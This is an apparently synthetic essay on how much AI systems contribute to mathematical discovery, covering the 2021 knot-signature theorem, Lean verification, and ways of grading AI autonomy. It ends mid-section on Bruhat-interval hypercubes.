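# What machine-aided conjecture discovery shows about automating scientific insight

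## The stages of a mathematical discovery and the method of 2021

Machine-aided conjecture discovery is the use of computers to find patterns among mathematical objects, which people or other programs then turn into precise statements and try to prove. Mathematicians looked for patterns in calculated data long before modern AI. Gauss and others used hand-calculated tables of primes to conjecture the prime number theorem, and in the 1960s Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer used computer calculations to arrive at a conjecture that later became a Millennium Prize problem. In December 2021 a team from the AI company DeepMind and the universities of Oxford and Sydney described a way to give part of this work to neural networks. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) sets out the general method and reports two new results from it, one about knots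 and one in the algebra of symmetry. In both cases, mathematicians stated and proved the theorems after neural networks found patterns in the data.

Machines now do much more than that. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge published an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how people rushed to check the proof by computer. The 2021 work is still a good place to start when asking whether AI can automate insight or only assist people who have it, because the team published a fairly detailed account of which steps were done by the machine and which by people.

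### Conjectures, proofs and Lean certificates

A conjecture is a precise mathematical statement that people believe or suspect to be true but nobody has proved. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Computers have confirmed it up to about 4 × 10¹⁸, but it is still a conjecture because infinitely many even numbers remain unchecked.

A long run of confirming examples sometimes ends in a counterexample. In 1919 George Pólya considered the statement that, for any limit above 1, at least half of the whole numbers from 1 up to that limit have an odd number of prime factors (counting repeats, so 18 = 2 × 3 × 3 has three). The statement holds for every limit from 2 to 906,150,256 but fails at 906,150,257.

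A proof removes this kind of doubt. It is a chain of logical steps that leads from accepted assumptions to the statement and covers every case at once. Once a conjecture has a proof, it becomes a theorem. Mathematicians leave many small steps out of the proofs they publish and trust expert readers to fill them in, whereas a formal proof includes every step. The mathematician Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. It has far too many steps to check by hand, so people use software.

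The most popular software for this among mathematicians is Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. A small program at its centre, the kernel, checks every proof, and a proof that passes is a Lean certificate. People writing proofs can draw on mathlib, a shared library that by Hales's figures holds nearly 300,000 theorems already proved in Lean. Writing formal proofs used to be very slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean.

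According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, a certificate from Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the one anyone meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Two lines of Lean code seem to express this, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false. It still compiles, although no proof of it would. In practice, about 38 of the 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026 came with code that does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

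The kernel is software too, and AI agents found bugs in it during 2026. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Lean now comes with four additional kernels, so anyone can recheck a proof with several independent programs. If they all accept it, and a competent person has read the statement and the definitions behind it, there is very little reason to doubt that the theorem is true, though the proof may not help anyone understand why.

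### Five stages, with one old example

A proof comes late in the life of a discovery. It is useful to separate five stages:

1. choosing a question and how to represent it
2. finding a pattern
3. stating a conjecture
4. proving it
5. explaining it

Leonhard Euler's formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces, shows what each stage involves. Someone first has to decide to count corners, edges and faces and to ignore lengths and angles. This choice of representation is not obvious, since most of what one would normally measure on a solid is a length or an angle. Given the counts, it is easy to spot that the number of faces equals the number of edges, minus the number of corners, plus 2.

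A conjecture must also specify which solids the pattern covers. A rectangular picture frame with mitred joints has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, but the formula gives 18 faces. It fails because the frame has a hole. The formula is true for convex solids, which have no holes or dents, although Euler never managed to prove it rigorously.

An explanation lets a person see why a result holds and use the idea elsewhere. Part of the explanation here is that drawing a diagonal across any face with four or more sides adds one edge and one face to the solid, so edges minus faces stays the same. Seeing this naturally leads a person to ask what else leaves the balance unchanged, and that question leads into topology, the study of properties that survive bending and stretching. A correct proof does not always provide such an explanation.

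Mathematicians seldom go through these stages in order. When they find a counterexample, they go back and restate the conjecture, and if they can't complete a proof, they may go back further and change what they count.

### The framework of Davies and colleagues

The method of 2021 starts with a kind of object, z, and two descriptions of it, X(z) and Y(z). A mathematician suspects that the two are related but does not know the rule. In Davies and colleagues' toy example, z is a convex polyhedron, X(z) is a list of four numbers (corners, edges, volume and surface area) and Y(z) is the number of faces.

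Next the mathematician generates a dataset, using software to compute X and Y for many objects drawn from a distribution the mathematician picks. These might be the first N objects, if they come in a natural order, or a random sample.

The next step is supervised learning, which fits a function to examples with known answers. The function is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with thousands of adjustable numbers. A training program repeatedly runs the network on an example's X, compares the output with the true Y, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. If this goes well, the resulting function f̂ satisfies f̂(X(z)) ≈ Y(z). For both of the paper's real applications, training took no more than several hours on a machine with a single graphics processor.

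A network can fit its training examples and still be useless on others, so the team tests it on fresh examples from the same distribution. They count a relation as found if the accuracy on these is statistically better than chance. Beating chance is good evidence that X carries some information about Y, at least for objects of the sampled sort, but failing to beat it is only weak evidence that X carries none, since a real pattern may be too complicated for that particular network and training procedure.

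When the network predicts well, the mathematician has a predictor but no formula, and nobody can read a theorem from thousands of fitted numbers. Attribution techniques help by measuring which inputs a trained network's predictions depend on most. Davies and colleagues used one called gradient saliency, which computes the derivative of the network's output with respect to each input, that is, how fast the prediction changes when that input changes a little. The prediction is sensitive to inputs with large derivatives, averaged over many examples, while inputs with derivatives near zero hardly matter.

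The mathematician uses that ranking to try to write down an exact candidate rule, f′, which is the conjecture. The first candidate is often wrong. The mathematician can then draw new examples from a region where counterexamples seem likely, or change what goes into X, and repeat the process. The mathematician also chooses among the candidates that fit the data, looking for one that seems interesting and plausible and, ideally, suggests how a proof might go. Davies and colleagues call the framework a "test bed for intuition", which seems a fair description of the early steps, where a person finds out with fairly little effort whether a hunch deserves more time.

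### Euler's formula by this route

In the notation of the paper, Euler's formula is

X(z) · (−1, 1, 0, 0) + 2 = Y(z).

The dot means multiplying each of the four numbers in X by the weight in the same position and adding the results. A cube with sides of length 1 has 8 corners, 12 edges, volume 1 and surface area 6. The weighted sum is −8 + 12 + 0 + 0 = 4, and adding 2 gives 6 faces. Doubling the sides increases the volume to 8 and the surface area to 24, but the cube still has 6 faces, so volume and surface area get weight 0.

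Suppose a network had learned this relation well from thousands of polyhedra. Gradient saliency would be large for corners and edges and close to zero for volume and surface area, so the mathematician could drop half of the inputs. The mathematician would still have to find the formula, including the minus sign and the 2. The version of the measure that the team applied to knots averages absolute values, which removes the signs, so it would show that corners and edges both matter but not that their effects have opposite signs.

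Every step is easy in this case. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that older methods of data-driven conjecture generation would rediscover the formula. They expect neural networks to be useful when X is a long list of numbers or a large graph and the relation is not a simple weighted sum. Even then, a simpler model may be enough. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which draws its examples from string theory, recommends starting with simple models such as linear regression or decision trees, because they often do as well as deep networks on structured mathematical data and a person can read them directly.

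The toy case also shows how much the result depends on the choice of examples. Suppose the dataset held only solids in which exactly three edges meet at every corner, as in a cube or a tetrahedron. For all of these, the number of faces is half the number of corners plus 2. A network could predict the number of faces perfectly from the corners alone, attribution would show that edges do not matter, and the mathematician would conjecture a rule that fails on the octahedron, which has 6 corners and 8 faces where the rule gives 5. Davies and colleagues state explicitly that whatever the later steps find holds only for the distribution the examples came from. Sampling is therefore a mathematical decision, and someone has to know the subject well enough to guess where a false pattern would fail.

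### Where the method works, and who does what

The paper describes three limits of the method. The method needs large datasets, so there must be a practical way to compute X and Y for a great many objects. The pattern must also show up in examples small enough to calculate. In much of mathematics it does not, and Pólya's statement is a mild case. Finally, in some areas the function may be hard for a network to learn.

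In their survey *AI for Mathematics*, Ju and Dong (2026) treat the 2021 paper as the pivotal demonstration of deep learning in mathematical research, though not as the first attempt. Carifio, Halverson and others had already used a much simpler model and attribution in string theory to reach a new conjecture, which people then proved. Ju and Dong also note that the method requires both expertise in machine learning and deep knowledge of the mathematics, and that the mathematical knowledge matters most when turning a correlation into a theory. Since people usually write the final proof as well, Ju and Dong judge that the degree of automation "remains limited".

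In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, a review that appeared days after the paper, the computer scientist Davis (2021) divided the knot project into eleven steps and found machine learning in two of them. The count should perhaps be three, since Davis lists training the network as a separate step. Counting steps is a crude way to measure machine learning's contribution, because those two or three could be the ones that mattered or ones that any competent statistician could have done quickly.

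Of the five stages, the network contributed only to finding a pattern, and only in a fairly narrow sense, because people had already chosen the objects and the two descriptions and already suspected a link. In the more recent *PatternMiner* (Zeng, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a language-model agent runs the process itself, from building the data and interpreting small trained models to stating conjectures and attempting proofs, although the researchers had to redirect it at a decisive point in one of their five problems. But the 2021 method is the simplest case for asking what a machine has automated when it finds the pattern and people do the rest.

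## What counts as insight, tested on the knot theorem of 2021

Whether the knot project automated any insight depends a lot on what the word means. A useful definition must be one that a machine could either meet or fail to meet. That rules out defining insight as just getting right answers on new examples, since a pocket calculator would then have it as well as the network of 2021. It also rules out defining insight as whatever machines cannot yet do, since no machine could then ever have any, however much it proved.

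### Insight and its neighbours

We can reasonably define insight as seeing which question, concept or relation makes a problem tractable or understandable. Whoever first thought of counting a solid's corners, edges and faces had an insight in this sense.

A good predictor gives the right output for a new input, possibly with no indication of why. Pattern detection goes a little further, because it shows that two things are related, and perhaps which of their properties are involved, but not necessarily what the relation is. Forming a concept means defining a new quantity or kind of object, ideally one that turns a messy relation into a simple one. Explanation, the last of the five stages, is distinct from all of these. Each stage can happen with or without insight. A search through data turns up many patterns, and anyone can define new quantities, so the insight lies in recognising which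 pattern or quantity makes progress on the problem possible.

The mathematician Henri Poincaré told a story of this kind about his own work. He had spent weeks on a class of functions he called Fuchsian. As he stepped onto a bus, it suddenly occurred to him that the transformations he had used to define them were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He had no proof but felt certain, and he checked the idea when he got home. Poincaré thought invention was mostly choosing, because known facts can be combined in endless ways and nearly all the combinations are useless.

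The topologist William Thurston, whose work on hyperbolic geometry underlies the knot theorem, argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1993) that mathematicians produce human understanding, and that theorems are only part of how they do it. He observed that people new to computers might print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that they didn't really want them. He lists seven ways to think about the derivative of a function, including as a speed, as the slope of a tangent and as a rule for manipulating symbols. A student who has only the symbolic rule can get a page of exercises right without knowing that the answers describe rates of change. Thurston also complained that the usual picture of mathematics, in which people define things and then prove theorems about them, leaves out where the questions come from.

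Thurston's standard for success is that people understand more. The definition of insight above is less demanding and does not require a human. A program would meet it by defining the key quantity in the knot theorem and choosing it over equally accurate formulas because a proof could start from it. Judging whether anything like this happened requires knowing what the quantity is.

### The signature and the natural slope

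In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space, like a tangled string with its ends joined. Two knots are the same if one can be deformed into the other without being cut. To tell knots apart, mathematicians calculate invariants, quantities that stay the same however the loop is tangled.

The signature, σ, is an algebraic invariant of a knot and is always an even whole number. Mathematicians calculate it by taking a surface whose edge is the knot, like a soap film on a wire, and recording in a symmetric matrix how loops on the surface link with one another. The signature is the number of positive eigenvalues of the matrix minus the number of negative ones. It limits which surfaces the knot can bound in four dimensions.

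Other invariants come from the shape of the space around the knot. For most knots this space has a hyperbolic geometry, in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. The knot determines this geometry completely, so volumes and lengths in it are invariants too. A hollow tube around the knot can be widened until it touches itself. The meridian is a loop that goes once around the tube the short way, and the longitude is a loop that runs along the whole knot. Cutting the tube's surface along both loops turns it into a flat parallelogram. If the parallelogram is drawn in the complex plane with the longitude along the real axis, the longitude side is a positive number λ and the meridian side is a complex number μ.

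Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, which contains the proof of the theorem, define the natural slope of a knot K as

slope(K) = Re(λ/μ) = λ · Re(μ) / |μ|²,

where Re means the real part. It measures how far the parallelogram leans, and a rectangle has slope 0. There is also a more physical description. Start on the meridian and walk straight away from it along the tube. By the time one gets back to the meridian, one has usually drifted some way around the tube, and the slope is the size of this drift, counted in meridians.

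The team found that the signature is roughly half the slope. With invented numbers, λ = 8 and μ = 1 + i, the real part of μ is 1 and |μ|² is 2, so the slope is 8 × 1 / 2 = 4 and the predicted signature is 2. For a real example, the stevedore knot has λ = 3.9279 and μ = 0.7237 + 1.0160i, which gives a slope of about 1.83. Half of that is 0.91, and the nearest even number is 0, which is the correct signature. A more complicated knot, listed in tables as 12a52, has slope −18.61. Half of that is −9.3, and the nearest even number is −10, but the signature is −8. The rule is good but not exact, and much of the work was finding out how large its error could be.

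### Who did what

Davis's breakdown of the project, together with the team's own two papers, gives roughly this division of labour:

| Step | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Look for a link between hyperbolic and algebraic invariants, and settle on the signature | The mathematicians |
| Choose about 12 hyperbolic invariants as inputs | The mathematicians |
| Compute invariants for about 2.7 million knots | Ordinary software, on families of knots that people chose |
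| Predict the signature with 78% accuracy | A neural network with three hidden layers of 300 units |
| Cut the inputs to three | Attribution on the network, which people then interpreted |
| Define the natural slope | The mathematicians |
| Show that signature and slope lie close to a straight line | Ordinary statistics |
| State a first conjecture | The mathematicians |
| Test it on about 36,000 specially built knots | The mathematicians designed the knots, and ordinary software did the computing |
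| Revise the conjecture with another invariant | The mathematicians, perhaps with a hint from the network |
| Prove it | The mathematicians |

The table makes the choice of question look tidier than it was. According to Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Becomes a Mathematical Collaborator* (2022), the models turned up many connections between invariants before András Juhász and Marc Lackenby, the two Oxford mathematicians on the project, settled on the signature. Most were already known, or known to be false, and Lackenby recalled that "we weeded out quite a lot of the stuff". People did this choosing, which is the kind Poincaré had in mind.

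Accounts also differ on the number of inputs. Davis counts about 12 but finds the paper unclear on this, Quanta gives 30, and *CVKAN* (2025), a later paper that uses a dataset from the project, lists 15 invariants. The number somewhat affects how much the network helped by narrowing them to three, since there are 220 ways to choose three inputs from 12 and 4,060 from 30.

The network did well. Chance accuracy would have been about 25%, and the network's errors were never larger than 2, the smallest possible error between even numbers. Attribution then singled out three inputs: λ and the real and imaginary parts of μ. A second network given only these three did about as well as the first, so the mathematicians learned that nearly all the information the first network had used was in the shape of one parallelogram. This finding is useful, and it counts as prediction and pattern detection in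 the senses above.

A list of three important inputs is still some way from a theorem. Geordie Williamson, the Sydney mathematician on the 2021 paper, writes in *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (2023) that it is notoriously difficult to get from a trained network to human understanding. He adds that the basic form of gradient saliency is apparently very brittle in practice. In the knot project, people reached that understanding by defining the natural slope. A topologist knows that λ and μ are two sides of a parallelogram and can therefore ask how far it leans, whereas the network received only columns of numbers. With the slope as its single input, a straight-line fit reached 78% accuracy, the same as the original network with all its inputs.

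A later experiment shows fairly clearly why this step was more than curve fitting. *KAN* (2024) introduces a type of small network that software can convert into formulas, and tests it on the same three inputs. One automatically generated formula predicted the signature with 84.0% accuracy, slightly better than the natural slope's 83.1% in the same comparison. But that formula nests sines, tangents and exponentials and has over twenty fitted constants. The researchers had to assume in advance that the answer was one polynomial divided by another to get something that looked like the slope. Ranking by accuracy would have picked the unusable formula. Preferring the slope takes some idea of what the numbers mean and what one might be able to prove.

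Even with the right concept, the first conjecture was wrong. It was that some constants c₁ and c₂ satisfy

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ vol(K) + c₂

for every hyperbolic knot, where vol is the volume of the space around the knot. Lackenby (2022), in *The Signature and Natural Slope of Hyperbolic Knots*, describes it as "verified in millions of cases, and then eventually disproved". The team found the counterexamples among 35,870 knots that they had built from braids for the purpose of breaking it.

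The proof paper explains why it fails. When three strands of a knot run in the same direction and are given q full twists, the slope changes by about −9q and twice the signature by about −8q as q grows, while the volume stays bounded. The gap therefore grows roughly like q, and no choice of constants can bound it. Random sampling would probably produce few knots like these, so someone had to suspect that heavily twisted knots were the ones to check.

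The revised statement, which they proved, is that there is a constant c such that

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) / inj(K)³

for every hyperbolic knot. Here inj is the injectivity radius, roughly half the length of the shortest loop in the space that one cannot shrink to a point. In the twisted knots it gets very small, which makes the right-hand side large enough. Quanta credits the mathematicians' trained intuition with adding it. Davies and colleagues mention that it was also among the next most important inputs in the attribution ranking. Both may be right, and it is hard to say how much the ranking helped.

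The proof shows where the "half" comes from. An older theorem by Gordon and Litherland computes the signature from any surface whose edge is the knot. The signature is half of a whole number that describes how the surface's edge winds around the knot, plus a correction that is small if the surface is simple. The team cut the space around the knot into tetrahedra, whose number is bounded in terms of vol/inj³, and built a surface through them whose winding number is the even number nearest to the natural slope. The signature is therefore about half the slope, with an error limited by the surface's complexity.

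The idea also passes the other test of an explanation, because it is useful elsewhere. Topologists often remove a tube around a knot and glue it back in a different way. The new space is usually hyperbolic, and the theorem helps locate the few exceptions.

### What the network contributed

Davis accepts the team's account of the work but questions its significance. Davis argues that the network's output showed only that three hyperbolic quantities largely predict the signature. People had to find the form of the relation, which is σ ≈ λa / 2(a² + b²) if μ = a + bi. The network also had no access to the knots themselves, only to numbers. As Davis told Quanta, those numbers could equally well have been sales records from McDonald's.

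Davis's other premise is that to grasp something intuitively in mathematics is to have it make sense in terms of something familiar, such as space, number or motion. No teacher tries to give students this kind of grasp by telling them that a pattern holds in some percentage of a million examples, mostly because of features A, B and C. Davis therefore rejects the claim that the network guided anyone's intuition. In Davis's view, it marked many possible conjectures as false and a few as perhaps worth studying, and the mathematicians did all the hard work.

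The premises about the output seem right, and nothing in the team's two papers contradicts them. The premise about intuition is weaker because it depends heavily on how intuition is defined. Thurston uses the word for sensing something without knowing where it comes from, and outside information can surely guide that sense without containing any intuition itself. Being told which three numbers matter is not understanding, but it led two topologists to think about one particular parallelogram.

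Davis also points out that the project became famous because AI was involved, so everyone on it had a reason to play up the AI's part. DeepMind made quite a strong claim in *Exploring the beauty of pure mathematics in novel ways*, writing that "we guided Professor Lackenby to discover a new quantity". The mathematicians have since been more modest. Lackenby (2023) refers to "fairly simple supervised learning" in *Using machine learning to formulate mathematical conjectures*. Williamson concludes that deep learning helps most with the more intuitive parts of mathematics, such as spotting patterns, guessing where counterexamples might lie and choosing what to calculate next. This is fairly close to Davis's own description, except that Williamson calls these tasks intuitive.

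The best reply to Davis is that mathematicians could have found the relation years earlier but didn't. Tables of knots and software for computing their invariants already existed, and Davies and colleagues call it surprising that such a simple connection "has been overlooked in an area that has been extensively studied". If marking a few hypotheses as promising were only a small help, we would expect someone to have found the relation without it.

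Some evidence suggests that such relations are hard to spot. *Illuminating new and known relations between knot invariants* (2022) describes an automated search for correlations in a knot database and concludes that relations involving several invariants are "either uncommon or subtle" compared with relations between single ones. The proof paper also notes that KnotInfo, a standard table, lists the real part of μ without its sign for knots with up to 12 crossings. This may have made the relation harder to see, because the slope has the same sign as the real part of μ, so anyone who compared that column with the signature would have seen a much weaker pattern.

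Still, a relation can also go unnoticed because nobody looks for it. Knot theorists had little reason to expect the lean of this parallelogram to be related to the signature, and testing a hunch with no theory behind it is a poor use of a month. My reading of the evidence would credit the network only with making it easier to look.

Davis also thinks the team could have managed without a neural network, and would have expected conventional statistics to be enough for millions of examples with a dozen inputs, three of which matter. Later work mostly supports this. The original network had about 200,000 adjustable numbers by Davis's count. *KAN* reports 81.6% accuracy with about 200, and mentions that a group at Georgia Tech reached 80% with an ordinary network of only 60, though these later researchers had the advantage of a dataset that others had already built around the right question.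 According to the proof paper, the link between the signature and the real part of μ already stood out in the team's first scatter plots, but elsewhere the paper credits machine learning with the observation. The choice of method matters little to the question of insight, because a regression that picked out the same three inputs would have had no more insight than the network did.

### BACON and the choice of variables

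A version of Davis's objection is much older than deep learning. In the late 1970s and the 1980s, Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and others developed BACON, a program that "rediscovered" physical laws from tables of numbers, including Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the sun, D, to the time it takes to orbit the sun, P.

BACON tried dividing one quantity by another if the two rose together, and multiplying them if one rose while the other fell. Suppose one planet has distance D = 1 and period P = 1, and another has D = 4 and P = 8. Both quantities rise, so the program tries D/P, which goes from 1 to 0.5. This falls as D rises, so it multiplies D/P by D and gets D²/P, which goes from 1 to 2. Now D²/P rises while D/P falls, so it multiplies those and gets D³/P², which is 1 for both planets. The program treats a constant quantity as a law, and this one is Kepler's third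 law.

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, argue that models like BACON are flawed because they start from hand-coded representations. They consider making sense of a chaotic situation, and deciding how to represent it, a central part of thinking. They also reject the defence that a separate module could supply the representations, because they hold that perception is inseparable from the rest of cognition, even in principle. Kepler began with years of observations of where planets appeared in the sky, and many ideas about what might matter, including musical harmonies and the regular solids. Once someone has reduced all that to two clean columns labelled D and P, the remaining search is short enough to do by hand.

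Much of this applies to the knot project. People chose the invariants and the target, and they relied on a good deal of earlier mathematics that had singled out the meridian and longitude as the right sides for the parallelogram. How data is represented still matters a great deal for modern networks. Williamson describes an experiment in which a network had great difficulty learning one of two mirror-image properties of permutations (reorderings of a list). When the researchers wrote the same permutations as matrices, the network learned both properties equally well.

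But the comparison with BACON is unfair to Juhász and Lackenby in one respect. BACON's designers knew Kepler's law, so they could hardly avoid choosing the columns that led to it. Juhász and Lackenby also narrowed the search by choosing the inputs, but they did not know what they would find, and most of the inputs they chose turned out to be irrelevant.

Some of the narrowing can also be automated. In another experiment in *KAN*, the researchers grouped the signature with the 17 other numbers and trained 200 networks to distinguish real knots from shuffled data, without specifying which number to predict. The experiment again found the link between the signature and the parallelogram, along with two other relations that were already known. The researchers acknowledge that they had not yet discovered anything new this way. People had still chosen the 18 numbers, so Chalmers and colleagues'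 objection applies to the list, though no longer to the choice of target.

### Removing one contributor

People often judge how much credit a contributor deserves by asking whether the result would have come without that contributor. The University of Oxford applied this test in its December 2021 announcement, saying that the progress "would have been difficult" without machine learning because there are so many knot invariants. Davis applied the same test in the remark about conventional statistics but reached the opposite conclusion.

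The rule gives sensible answers at first. Without the mathematicians, there would have been a network with 78% accuracy and no theorem. The theorem might still have been found without the network, perhaps later or from a scatter plot, though nobody can be sure. By this rule, the mathematicians clearly contributed more.

A result can depend completely on something that contributed no ideas to it. Without SnapPy, the program that computed the hyperbolic invariants, or something like it, there would have been no dataset and the project would have stopped. If we credit whatever a result depends on, SnapPy deserves as much credit as the mathematicians and probably more than the network, yet it contributed no ideas about signatures. According to Quanta, the collaboration goes back to a coffee break at the Royal Society in 2018, when Williamson got talking to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind.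 Without that conversation, there would probably have been no knot theorem in 2021.

The rule also fails in the other direction, by denying deserved credit for a discovery that someone else would have made later. Suppose a statistician would have found the same three inputs by regression a week later. Then the network gets no credit for finding them, because they would have been found anyway, and the statistician gets none because they never ran the regression. Likewise, if another topologist would have defined the natural slope in 2023, the people who defined it in 2021 get no credit for it.

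Whether the network was needed also depends on the time allowed. Without it, mathematicians might not have found the theorem within a year, but within a century they might have found it without any particular contributor.

The rule works better on single steps, when we ask what a replacement would have had to supply. A replacement for the network would have had to identify three inputs that predict the signature, and a few good plots might have been enough for that. Someone replacing Juhász and Lackenby would have had to think of the natural slope, suspect the twisted knots and find the proof. An AI system of late 2026 might well manage all of that, which would make Juhász and Lackenby easier to replace today, but the natural slope would still have been a human idea in 2021.

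## Collaborator or autonomous discoverer: how to tell

A discovery is called autonomous here if no person intervenes between a stated starting point and the result. The word is nearly useless without the starting point, as a case from early 2026 shows. Aletheia, an agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini language model, writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aletheia produced all the mathematics in a paper on eigenweights, which are constants in certain formulas of arithmetic geometry, without human intervention. The method came from a different field, one unfamiliar to the mathematicians who had raised the problem.

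Aletheia worked autonomously from the prompt to the proof, but the question came from three mathematicians who had calculated some eigenweights and could not find a general formula. The team had put a special case, whose answer the three already knew, into an internal benchmark. A model eventually solved it, which encouraged the team to give Aletheia the general case. People also wrote the final paper. They did quite a lot of the work if we count everything from finding a question in arithmetic geometry to finishing the paper.

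Systems also differ in the information they start with. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) contrasts a system that has access to all of mathematics, and so must go beyond everything known, with an imagined "MathZero" that gets only the foundations and has to rediscover the rest. The paper also suggests training a model on mathematics up to some date and comparing its discoveries with what people found afterwards. The knot network of 2021 started with a few columns of numbers, while Aletheia starts with what its model learned in training, plus a search engine.

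### Five questions

Most disagreements about autonomy become easier to follow if one asks five things separately:

1. Who chose the problem?
2. Who chose the data or the representation?
3. Who intervened during the run?
4. Who selected which outputs to show?
5. Who checked them?

People usually argue about the third. FirstProof, a challenge from February 2026, shows why it matters. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas from their current research whose proofs they had not published. Aletheia solved six by majority expert opinion, and an internal OpenAI model solved about five. The scores are close, but OpenAI acknowledged that people had guided its model and did not disclose how.

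The fourth question gets less attention than it should. Suppose a system proves a given lemma in one attempt out of ten, and an expert can recognise a correct proof. With 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. An expert who publishes only a correct proof has added no mathematical idea to it, but makes the system look far more reliable than it is.

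In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) are open about the human role. They pasted in the problems unchanged and did not interact with the agent, even to ask for clarification. But they ran two versions of it and used their own expertise to pick the preferred solution for each problem. One version solved four problems and the other five, so the total of six depends partly on this selection. They describe human selection among many attempts as a "potentially huge performance advantage", although the rules did not seem to forbid it.

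They also raise an awkward case between checking and intervening, in which a referee asks the AI to clarify a step and the AI fills a gap in the proof. They lean towards calling the result autonomous if the transcript is public and the referee supplied no mathematics. But knowing which step to ask about takes expertise, so an expert was still involved.

### The Birch Test

The best-known standard for AI discovery in mathematics began half as a joke. Participants at a conference in Cambridge watched a recorded lecture by Bryan Birch, of the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture. Chatbots had by common consent passed the Turing test, so they proposed a harder one and named it after Birch. As He (2025), in *Mathematics*, defines it, a discovery must be:

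- **Automatic:** no human intervenes in choosing the data, the literature or the algorithm.
- **Interpretable:** the statement means something to a human expert. A network that predicts well and gives no understanding fails.
- **Non-trivial:** the conjecture is significant to the scientific community.

*A Triumvirate of AI Driven Theoretical Discovery* (2024) gives a slightly different version, in which a mathematician must be unable to distinguish the statement from a human colleague's and experts must go on to work on it.

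In *Calabi-Yau at 50* (November 2026), He returned to the test and found that no major conjecture raised by AI had passed it. For example, the discovery of unstable singularities in the equations of fluid flow fails the Automatic criterion because experts steered it.

The first condition seems impossible to meet if taken literally, since somebody always chooses an algorithm when building the system. It becomes reasonable if it applies only to choices made after the system is built. A general model that chose its own topic and what to read would then meet it, even though a company had chosen its training text.

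A stranger problem with the non-triviality test is that it favors conjectures nobody can prove for a while. *A Triumvirate of AI Driven Theoretical Discovery* says the knot relations of 2021 fail the test because results of that kind were "either readily proven" or not influential enough. Resistance to proof was a fair proxy for depth when proofs took people years, but if a second AI system can prove the first one's conjecture overnight, experts have nothing left to work on, however good the conjecture was.

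Das (2026), in *Mapping Mathematical Hardness*, tries to replace this judgement with a number. Das converts machine-generated conjectures about twin primes to points in a space where similar statements lie close together, then measures their distance from a cluster of known conjectures, adjusted for the cluster's spread. This distance might catch statements that are garbled or badly out of place, but it seems unlikely to measure importance, since a dull variation on a famous conjecture would lie close to the original. Das accepts that people still have to judge non-triviality.

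### Scales of autonomy and novelty

Several groups grade AI's role in a discovery by degree instead of pass or fail. Feng and colleagues propose two scales, modeled on the levels used for self-driving cars. The first classifies the work as primarily human, collaborative or essentially autonomous, depending on how much the AI contributed. The second rates the result's mathematical significance as Level 0 (negligible novelty), 1 (minor novelty), 2 (publishable research), 3 (major advance) or 4 (landmark breakthrough). They rate the eigenweights paper as autonomous and publishable, and three of Aletheia's solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős as autonomous but of negligible novelty. They place none of their results at Level 3 or 4.

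Rating autonomy and importance on separate axes is an improvement, because the two are easy to confuse in a headline. But the autonomy axis has only three levels, and it does not show whether a person chose the problem, steered the run or sorted the outputs.

Other scales measure only control, and their definitions of full control differ. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a well-posed question and a plan, leaves it alone for two days, and then checks the proof.

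- *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted research, would put this at Level 4, its highest, where the researcher still brings the idea and outlines the plan.
- *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper on an open language model, has a scale for running experiments on which this is about L4 out of L5. The top level requires the AI to identify the research questions itself.
- *AutoResearch AI* (2026) has levels from L0 to L4 and asks who controls the workflow, who executes it and who has authority to accept the result. Since a person does the accepting, this is roughly L2.

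The same two days of work could therefore be at the top of one scale and in the middle of another, so readers can learn almost nothing from "Level 4" unless they know which scale is being used.

A plain record of what happened may be more useful than any level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues suggest publishing a "human-AI interaction card", which lists each human prompt and AI response in order and links to the full text. The only human entries on the card for FirstProof are the problem and a fixed prompt for a model to check and format the solution.

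### A hypercube found overnight

The next case has a fairly complete record. A permutation is a way of arranging n numbered cards. In the Bruhat order, one permutation lies below another if a series of swaps leads from the first to the second and each swap leaves the cards more disordered. An interval consists of everything between two such permutations. Small intervals are often hypercubes, but large ones hardly ever are. In a hypercube, the members can be labeled with strings of bits so that moving up the order means changing 0s to 1s.

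In *Bruhat Intervals That Are Large Hypercubes*, Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of shuffles with a large d-invariant, a whole number that a computer can quickly calculate for any pair. The team, which included Geordie Williamson of the 2021 paper, already knew how to reach 2n − 4 for even n and 2n − 5 for odd n, and wanted to know whether larger values were possible.

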